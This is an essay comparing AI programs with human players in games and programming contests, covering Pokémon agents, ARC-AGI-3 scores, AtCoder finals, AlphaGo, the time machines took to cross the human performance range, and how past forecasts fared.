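Any comparison of training is rough, because developers count games or examples while human experts count hours or years. Metamon, a family of specialist agents for Pokémon battles, has the largest total below. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) puts its training data at more than 20 million battles, most of them between programs.

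| Learner | Practice | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, to match its predecessor | 200,000 games | 27 years at 20 games a day |
| Falco, the AlphaDogfight winner | At least 4 billion examples | 111,000 hours of flight, if each example is one of its ten decisions a second |
| Metamon | More than 20 million battles | 2,700 years at 20 battles a day |
| Banger, Falco's human opponent | More than 2,000 hours in the F-16 | The same |
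| Elite table tennis players who faced Ace | More than ten years, now about 20 hours a week | Over 10,000 hours, if they always trained that much |

On these assumptions, Falco had roughly 50 times Banger's flying experience. The gap in relevant practice was probably larger, because a pilot spends only part of their flying hours dogfighting. TD-Gammon's amount of practice is much closer to what a dedicated person could manage in a lifetime.

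The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines, because Banger came to his first flight with good eyesight, quick hands and years of schooling, and had instructors, while Falco had to learn everything through rewards. Chollet's definition counts such prior knowledge as well as experience, but there is no agreed way to convert eyesight or schooling into hours of flight.

People can also play sensibly without practice. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed more than 1,000 participants a total of 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. The games were variations on getting several pieces in a row, with different boards and winning conditions.

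In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games and estimated who would win, without playing. A simple model explained 81% of the variation in their answers, about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. The model looks only one move ahead, evaluates each move by how it helps its own side or blocks the other, and simulates about six complete games. For the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the correct result, people's estimates tracked it reasonably well (R² = 0.62). However, the games all resembled tic-tac-toe, so the participants already had some relevant experience.

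### What happened when the game changed

The poor results of some driverless cars at Imola suggest that a program's skill may not carry over to a new map. But a brake fault stopped one of those cars, so the circuit wasn't the only problem.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, ran a cleaner test with small puzzle games. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the games, then tried the harnesses on others that the researchers hadn't seen. A harness is software around a model that can feed it the state of the game, store its notes or give it tools. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that with one harness, the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model still scored 0% with that harness.

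Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same company, had a similar problem without a special harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, the model scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

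These cases involve few games, and none of them repeats the original Go or StarCraft match with one rule changed. They still show that a high score on one game can be a poor predictor of the score on a similar one.

### Specialists, general-purpose models and people at Pokémon

Karten and colleagues organized a contest in 2025 in which specialist agents and general-purpose models attempted the same two tasks. More than 100 teams took part. One task was competitive Pokémon battling, in which two players choose moves simultaneously without knowing everything about each other's team. The other was a race through the opening of the role-playing game *Pokémon Emerald*, ending with the defeat of the first gym leader.

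Win rate is a poor measure of skill on the website Pokémon Showdown because the site pairs players of similar strength, so nearly everyone wins about half their games. An earlier program based on a language model had a reported win rate of 49% there, but *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that any program not far below human level would get about the same result. GXE, the estimated chance of beating a random opponent on the site's ladder, is a more useful statistic.

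Metamon's strongest agent has a GXE of 82% under the rules of the first Pokémon games and between 63% and 71% under four later sets of rules. Karten and colleagues consider their best agents competitive with top human players but not superhuman.

No team that relied mainly on a language model reached the final brackets. Thirteen of the 16 places went to teams that had extended Metamon, which the organizers had given to everyone, so the starting kit partly explains the success of reinforcement learning. FoulPlay, which won the final under the newest rules 50–14, searched ahead through possible battles and judged them with a custom evaluation function. It was not a learned agent. The time limit was also too short for the language models, which often ran out of time or switched to a simpler method. The organizers later added a leaderboard with a much longer timer.

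The race gives a clearer comparison with people, because everyone covers the same route.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning program | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry based purely on a language model with a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the organizers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
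| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |
| General-purpose models without a harness | Made almost no progress |

The best program took less than half as long as the best language-model entry but more than twice as long as the best human. The language models were slow partly because the game kept running while they worked out a move. The team Deepest finished fifth but needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

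Heatz combines a general-purpose model with specialist training. Its developers had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each one. They then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The language model contributed knowledge about the game, and the specialist training made the program fast. If this method works elsewhere, general-purpose models could make specialists cheaper to build, even for games that the general-purpose models play badly.

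Karten and colleagues also compared 16 models' battle scores with their results on 49 standard tests of language models. They call battling "nearly orthogonal" to those tests, with an average correlation of 0.45. That seems too strong a conclusion from so few models. A single correlation of 0.45 among 16 models has an approximate 95% interval of −0.06 to 0.77, and the test most closely related to battling had a correlation of 0.77. Still, good scores on standard tests don't seem to guarantee good play.

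Newer models are still much slower than the best people at a similar task. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of *Pokémon Blue* they used before earning the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. A fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck near the start. The human world record is about 40,435 frames, so even Opus 5 took about four times as long, though an ordinary player would also be much slower than the record.

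### Three years of programming contests in two

Programming contests suit general-purpose models better, since writing code doesn't require a camera or a controller. OpenAI used a group of these models to solve all 12 ICPC problems in September 2025. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions.

The Japanese site AtCoder runs two kinds of contest, both with problems that are new to all entrants. Its algorithm contests have several problems with exact answers. Its heuristic contests have one optimization problem that is too hard to solve exactly, such as planning a factory's production, and rank entrants by the quality of their solutions.

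Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, entered its program ALE-Agent in the regular heuristic contests. ALE-Agent placed 21st out of 1,000 entrants in May 2025, according to the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The table shows the later contests.

| Contest | Time allowed | Program's result | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 heuristic world final | 10 hours | OpenAI second | Model comparable to o3 |
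| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | Sakana first, ahead of 804 people | 4,773 model calls, about $1,300 |
| 2026 heuristic world final | 2 days, with no submissions overnight | OpenAI first | Amount of computing not reported |
| 2026 algorithm world final | 7 hours | OpenAI first, 5 of 5 problems | Model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, no internet |

#### Psyho's win in 2025

Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won the 2025 heuristic final. He scored 1.81 trillion points, about 9.5% more than OpenAI's 1.65 trillion, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*. Everyone had to wait five minutes between submissions. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for the whole ten hours without human help. It led early, but Psyho overtook it with a late improvement, despite having hardly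 slept during three days of contests.

According to heise, all the entrants used identical hardware from AtCoder, but that can hardly include the computers that ran OpenAI's model. heise describes the model as specially adapted, while OpenAI says it doesn't train its systems for particular contests. Both could be true if the adaptation was general training in reasoning or a suitable harness. OpenAI also sponsored the event, though nothing suggests this affected the scores.

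#### Sakana's win over 804 people

The problem in AHC058, held on 14 December 2025, involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Contestants had to write a program that chose which machines to upgrade over 500 steps. Upgrading higher-level machines early can greatly increase later production, because the gains compound.

ALE-Agent's solution began with a greedy method, which repeatedly takes the upgrade that looks best at the moment. Sakana AI explains that the agent gave machines a "virtual power", a value for what they would produce once running, so the method didn't ignore long-term investments. The agent then used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the plan and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Small changes rarely lead from one overall strategy to another, so ALE-Agent also rebuilt large sections of the plan at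 once. The person who wrote the problem hadn't expected that approach.

The agent found its solution through a lot of trial and error. In four hours, it called GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Gemini 3 Pro 2,119 times, an average of about 20 calls a minute. It wrote several programs in parallel, summarized what had worked and used the summary in the next round. It made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place.

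Parallel attempts help because they make unlikely ideas much more likely to turn up. If one attempt finds a winning idea with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts finds it is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An idea that turns up on average once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. ALE-Agent's attempts weren't independent, because later ones built on earlier ones, but making many attempts still gives a rare idea more chances to appear. The method also needs a reliable way to recognize the best attempt, which the contest's scoring provides.

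Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and is one of the world's top players, had expected language models to find it difficult. He was impressed by the annealing method but thought people still did better on the greedy part and reasoned more accurately. He thought the agent's advantage was how many things it could try. Sakana AI also gave the agent knowledge about this kind of problem, so it wasn't a plain general-purpose model.

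ALE-Agent beat all 804 opponents in one contest, but it had entered several earlier contests without winning. Its overall rating of 2592, which corresponded to 66th place among active users, is a better guide to its usual level than that win.

#### OpenAI's two wins in 2026

OpenAI won both world finals the following year. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers chose a heuristic problem intended to suit people. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered an extra 600,000 yen to a human who finished first and beat OpenAI's model, but nobody won it. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score, though he stressed that this was a guess.

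The algorithm final is easier to judge. OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. None of the 12 human finalists solved problems C or E. The system failed several times on D and E in the first two hours, then solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that its systems couldn't have solved most of the set six months earlier.

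Each heuristic final has only one problem, so the 2025 defeat and the 2026 win are single results on different tasks. The winning margin in 2026 was large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used in each final, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from a better model.

Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which were trained specifically for their games, the entrants in these contests didn't need separate training for each problem. But every problem belonged to a familiar genre with a published archive and automatic scoring. Chollet asks what happens when both the problem and its genre are unfamiliar.

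### Games that nobody has seen before

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to test whether a win in one game carries over to other tasks. It has 135 turn-based games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation deliberately made the other 110 different.

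#### What the human baseline means

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people who had never seen the game before tried each one, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation rejected or revised any game that failed this test. The 100% figure does not mean that a typical person finishes every game, although for many games six or more people did.

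The score compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is the upper median among people who completed the level, so those who failed don't affect it. Apart from a small bonus for beating people, the score for a completed level is:

S = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The test stops a model that takes more than about five times as many actions as the human baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%.

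The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. That is equivalent to completing the first level at human efficiency in about one game in 13 and failing every other level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% from an earlier version of the results, which used the second-best of the ten human players as the baseline.

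#### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

The following table separates two kinds of test. In the standard test, every company's model gets the same simple interface. In the other, the model uses context-management features designed by its own provider. Alberto gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Date | Model | Standard test | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
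| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Before July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI published the 38.3% figure after Sol's low score puzzled its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard test had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two percentages may cover different sets of games.

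Memory made just as much difference to GPT-6 Astra. In the current standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's context management, it scored 96.7% at its lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than in the standard test at its highest. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard test. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake. In the standard test, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for about two months.

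The standard test suits ranking models from different companies. The 99.9% is arguably a fairer score for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the game doesn't forget every thought they don't write down. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all customers if testers report them and their cost, but he rejects software built for the benchmark.

#### How Astra compares with people

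ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had predicted that models would need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. Once a model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

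This is the strongest evidence so far against Chollet's original criticism, because it measures learning in new games instead of skill in a practised one. But it counts only actions in the game, not the model's earlier training or its reasoning between moves, which has no time limit. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

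The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained on similar games. Both companies developed them after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have generated thousands of similar puzzles for practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence of such training on an earlier series of puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. There is no such evidence for Astra, and the private games differ from the public ones, but Opus 5's weaker results on Witness are a reason for caution.

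Another doubt is about what made the games hard. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as similar as possible. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that some of the models' early failures came from difficulty with grids and space, not from an inability to discover rules. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, since the right harness let a model with the same view of the board score 97.1%. But that harness also let the model process its past observations with computer code, which may have made the grids easier to handle. The *DiG-bench* result can't settle the matter, because it covers only five games and one model, and the text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic.

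### What still separates a contest from a job

For three decades, every winner was a specialist, which was the simplest reason to doubt that winning a game showed general competence. In some important cases, this is no longer true. A model comparable to GPT-5.6 beat the best competitive programmers, and GPT-5.6 Sol has finished a Pokémon game, according to OpenAI. Astra has reached human efficiency in dozens of games that its developers had not seen.

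The results are still very uneven. In the month of its release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, while a comparable model was solving programming problems that defeated all 12 finalists. A prediction of the puzzle score based on the programming score would have been badly wrong. The gap is smaller in the later tests with better memory, but 38.3% is still well below what ordinary people achieved on games that were new to them.

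*ARC-AGI-3* suggests an explanation, arguing that current reasoning models can automate a field when they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming contests meet both conditions unusually well. In the puzzle games, models lack the knowledge but still get clear feedback, because a level ends when the player has won. Astra's success suggests that models need prior knowledge less than the paper claimed in April.

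All of these contests still give the agent feedback. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the open-ended real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Someone who runs a research programme or reorganizes a hospital has to decide what the goal is, may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and can't start over. Trying a thousand plans in parallel is much less useful in that kind of work, because nobody can score the plans and pick the best.

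Task length also limits how far a contest win carries over. The longest AtCoder final lasted two days, and Sakana AI lists tasks of several days or more as a future challenge for its agent. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, which is more relevant here than a contest rank. But a long task with an automatic score can be easier for a program than a short one where people disagree about the quality of the result.

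## How fast machines passed through the human range, and how forecasts fared

OpenAI's entry at AtCoder's heuristic final went from second place to first in a year. Sony's table tennis robot lost to professionals, then about a year later beat most of those it played. Chess programs took roughly half a century to go from beginner to champion level. News reports usually give only the date and the expert who lost, which hides this difference in speed.

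Measuring how fast programs improved at a game requires knowing when they reached at least two skill levels, and a champion's defeat gives the date for only one. Suppose programs beat the champions of two games in the same month, having reached beginner level 30 years earlier in the first game and three years earlier in the second. If the gap between beginner and champion is similar in both games, programs improved ten times as fast at the second.

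The human range is the span of skill in a task from an untrained beginner to the best living expert. The time machines take to cross it is how much warning people get between a program that plays like a novice and one that nobody can beat.

### Five estimates of the crossing time

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* is one of five such estimates that AI Impacts published in 2020. The table's fifth row covers sorting photographs into categories, which is a test rather than a contest but still a useful comparison.

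| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines reach top human level | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The beginner dates are mostly guesswork. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which tried to answer the same question for other tasks, found that developers often test their programs only against experts, leaving no record of when those programs overtook beginners or average players.

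Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman, if the crossing is dated from 1957 to 2006. The 1957 program's rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the end point because a program called Rybka reached 2902 that year on a Swedish list of chess programs, passing Kasparov's 2851, then the highest rating any human had reached. It didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win because winning one match doesn't prove that a program has the higher rating. But *AI Impacts' Historic trends in chess AI* puts the start of superhuman chess in 1997, which would cut the crossing time to 40 years. The 2006 comparison is also imperfect, because the Swedish list rates programs on their games against each other, while Kasparov earned his rating against people.

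With either end point, the programs' rate of improvement did not visibly change after the champion's defeat. Programs gained an average of 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since programs passed the best human.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on estimates of early programs' strength from the Go programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki, because those programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The estimates show only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. Since the first Go program dates from 1968, crossing the human range took between 30 and 49 years.

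The end point for Go is AlphaGo's 3–0 win in May 2017 over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three wins are compatible with a win rate as low as 29%, so Grace adds a second result. In October 2017, DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, a lead of 363 Elo points. The new version would win more than half its games against Ke if the May version would win more than 11%, and even 29% is well above that. This calculation assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another. The attacks on KataGo show that it sometimes doesn't, but 2017 is still a reasonable date.

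The evidence for when draughts programs entered and left the human range is weak at both ends. *AI Impacts' Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* bases the start date on a 1956 television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program. Nobody knows how well it played, though IBM's shares reportedly rose after the company showed it to shareholders. The end date comes from a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without beating him. The draws suggest that the two were close in strength, but they are not evidence that the program was superhuman.

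The StarCraft estimate spans two different games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts from 1998, when the original game came out, because people who write StarCraft-playing programs said in private conversations that they thought a program could have beaten a new player from the start. It ends with AlphaStar's 2018 win over MaNa at the sequel, StarCraft II. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win puts AlphaStar at a high professional level under the disputed conditions of that match. The published figure is 21 years, although the two dates are 20 years apart.

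The three-year figure for ImageNet is the most striking, but it is based on the fewest people. In this test, a program or person gets five guesses at the category of a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) measured the untrained level by testing five people, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The AlexNet network beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, but the best of the five people did better. The trained level comes from a single person, who learned many of the categories and then had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 images. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.1 percentage points, so the 4.5% that a network achieved in 2015 isn't clearly better. A person who practised for years might improve on 5.1%, but nobody has had a reason to practise that long.

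Part of the apparent acceleration in the table arises because, in 2020, the list could include only finished crossings. A task that began in 1998 could therefore have taken 22 years at most, while chess had 63 years available. A game that programs took up in 1998 and still play badly has no row. The image classifiers had also spent more than 14 years below the untrained human level before their three-year climb through the human range.

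### AlphaGo's three matches

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested promising moves, and the value network estimated which side would win from a given position. The search explored sequences of likely moves, evaluated the positions they led to, and spent most of its time on the sequences that looked best. AlphaGo learned first from human games on the Go server KGS and then from self-play.

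In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, 5–0. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that many reports left out five informal games, played with less time per move, of which Fan won two. The score over all ten games was 8–2, which is compatible with equal strength.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger player than Fan and still thought he could win. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016, five months after the Fan match. Given Lee's strength, those four wins were a much better result than the five against Fan. Fourteen months later, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0. The program changed between matches, so the three scores measure three different versions.

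Many people said at the time that experts had expected such a result to take another ten years or more. Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading Go program Crazy Stone, was one expert who had predicted this. Brundage argues that this was never a consensus, because nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on computer Go. In 2015, Michael Bowling, who led work on a program that essentially solved a simpler form of poker, told him that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Specialists in game AI had also agreed, at a gathering about a year before the announcement, that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress.

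The best forecast came from extending the trend in past results. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita used the past strength of Go programs to predict that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

That trend had been fairly steady over the long run. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. Progress was much less even over shorter periods. Until 2000, the winner of a yearly computer Go competition could challenge strong young human players for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and didn't change over another three years.

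Progress in computer Go sped up again just before AlphaGo appeared. Two researchers at Facebook raised their program by two or three amateur ranks in a few months using neural networks. The program Zen, which had been stronger than the vast majority of hobby players since about 2011, briefly reached a higher rank in January 2016, reportedly also using neural networks.

### How much came from hardware and effort

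Brundage argues that people compared AlphaGo with programs that had far less computing power and far fewer people working on them. He doesn't dispute that AlphaGo was impressive.

DeepMind had published Elo ratings for many versions of AlphaGo that differed only in hardware. The smallest used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), and was rated about 2200. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and was rated well above 3000. Among human players, that is the difference between an amateur and a professional. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer CPUs than the smallest AlphaGo and no GPUs, and Brundage estimates that it was only slightly weaker.

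Earlier programs had also gained a lot from better hardware. Grace reports that Go programs gained around 100 Elo points each time their computing power doubled, with smaller gains at the top. The number of CPUs doubled 5.3 times from the smallest AlphaGo to the largest, and the number of GPUs doubled 8.1 times. At 100 points per doubling, the rating should have risen by 530 to 810 points, but it rose by well over 800.

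AlphaGo's team had 15 to 20 people, including experts on computer Go, whereas most earlier programs were written by one or two people or a university group. Its developers also had a large collection of human games to train it on, and they wrote some Go knowledge into the search by hand. Brundage concludes that people should be at least slightly less surprised by the result than they were, because a large group of experts with a huge computer ought to beat a trend set by hobbyists.

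He also inferred that if more hardware alone can raise a program from amateur to professional level, the human range may be a narrow band within the range of possible skill. A team that took up Go ten or twenty years later might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step with the same method. He had seen something similar in Atari games, where programs were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score across the games was about six times the human level.

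This is consistent with Go programs taking 30 years or more to cross the range. For most of that time, computers were too slow and teams too small for the methods that eventually worked. A crossing time covers the whole history of a field, including the years when hardly anyone was trying.

Just before the match with Lee, Brundage tested his own view with a forecast. DeepMind's published ratings came from games at two seconds per move. He extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and rating to about five minutes per move, which gave a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee's level, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo's 4–1 win fits that forecast, but it can't show that hardware was enough, because DeepMind had spent the months since October improving the program in every way it could.

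### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is among those who see AlphaGo as a sign that AI can advance in sudden jumps. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument for this view, that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance even though nearly everything in it already existed, including its basic network components and the chips it trained on. A series of small technical steps therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in what a program can do.

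A graph of AlphaGo's rating inside DeepMind would probably have looked smooth from month to month, but nobody outside the company could see those ratings, so they would not have helped anyone else predict the result.

The argument from hardware is also less decisive than it looks. The old trend of one stone a year already included gains from faster computers, so only the hardware AlphaGo used beyond the usual yearly improvement can explain a departure from the trend. Some of the progress clearly came from the method, because AlphaGo's networks without any search played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games before each move.

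Brundage had said that success through self-play alone would raise his estimate of how general the method was. The October 2017 version succeeded that way. It used no human games and still beat the version that had beaten Ke, so the KGS games can't have been essential.

AI Impacts has a way to put a number on such jumps. *AI Impacts' Discontinuous progress investigation (2015)* measures how many years early an advance arrived:

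jump in years = (new level − previous level) / past progress per year − years since the previous level

Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

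The group examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, and found a large, clear jump above the earlier trend in 12 of them. It had picked areas that looked likely to contain jumps, so ordinary trends probably have fewer. Neither of its two AI cases had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. These cases were AlexNet, which had only two years of earlier competition results to set the trend, and the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018.

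The largest jump in chess came around 2008, when the Swedish list added new hardware and a much stronger program at about the same time. AI Impacts estimates the jump at four years of progress, while *AI Impacts' Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates it to 2007 and gives a little over five. The method therefore leaves room for judgement even when the data are good.

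Go is missing from the 21 areas, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts describing recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. Whether Go showed a jump would depend heavily on the baseline. If AlphaGo really came ten years early, the jump was just large enough to count as moderate, but measured against Yamashita's line, AlphaGo came a year late and there was no jump.

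Some people have also called AlphaZero, which learned several games with one method, a jump. AI Impacts says it has not investigated the claim, and that a single case among many areas of AI research wouldn't change its expectations much. It would become more confident that AI progress is jumpy if the jump turned out to be real and researchers had already been working hard to improve the same measure.

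In 2016, someone could have run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, as Brundage suggested, and measured how far they still trailed it. Without that result, the fairest reading is that AlphaGo came a few years earlier than the trend implied and that money explains a good part of the difference. Dates are still hard to predict, because a company can decide to spend money at any time and may not disclose its progress right away. DeepMind did not announce the Fan Hui match for three months.

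### Four contest forecasts from 2016

A few months after Lee's defeat, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI would reach a list of milestones, and 352 replied. Four of the milestones were contests with human experts. The table gives the median date by which respondents thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
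|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 2019 | People were still ahead in 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, in a different format |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using only video of the screen | 2021 | AlphaStar doesn't qualify |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached around the end of 2025 |

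In Angry Birds, the player launches birds at structures and has to predict how the structures will fall. Researchers hold a regular contest for programs, which ends with a challenge against people. Most entrants are small university teams with far fewer resources than DeepMind, and that may explain the missed forecast better than the game's difficulty does.

Whether the poker forecast came true depends on how strictly one reads its wording. Pluribus played separate hands and began each with a full stack of chips, while the World Series is a tournament in which stacks rise and fall and most players win nothing. On a strict reading the forecast is unconfirmed, because nobody has shown that a program can handle the tournament format. On a loose reading, playing "well enough to win" the event is a low standard, since amateurs have won it with some luck, and a program might have met it before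 anyone answered the survey. Most people would count Pluribus as close enough to what was forecast.

The StarCraft forecast required the program to see only the screen, and the researchers' median date passed without a qualifying result. Korzekwa pointed out in September 2019 that the forecast had not yet resolved, because AlphaStar received a list of units from the game's software. The version on the European ladder that year did too, and it wasn't clearly better than the best players. Someone who knew only that AI had beaten StarCraft professionals in 2018 would wrongly conclude that the researchers had been three years too cautious.

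The Putnam is a yearly exam for university students in North America, with a maximum of 120 points and problems so hard that the typical score is close to zero. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The model had far more computing time than the six hours students get, and the problems had been public for almost a year. Even so, a result forecast to take about 34 years took fewer than ten.

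The same survey asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The median answer was about 18 years, or 2034. Lee may have played 50,000 games in his life, whereas AlphaGo had played many millions against itself, so neither its win over him nor any of its later victories settled the forecast.

### Whether AlphaStar came early

After AlphaStar's wins became public in January 2019, Korzekwa asked Facebook friends, colleagues and members of an online group whether they had expected a program of its level by then. He received 22 replies and discarded two from people who had failed an attention check.

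| Expected AlphaStar's level of play | People |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 |
| Around that time | 8 |
| Later | 7 |
| Had no expectation | 4 |

Among people who had an expectation, the average expected date was nine months after the announcement, with more weight given to those who rated themselves as more expert. The median person had expected the event around the time it happened.

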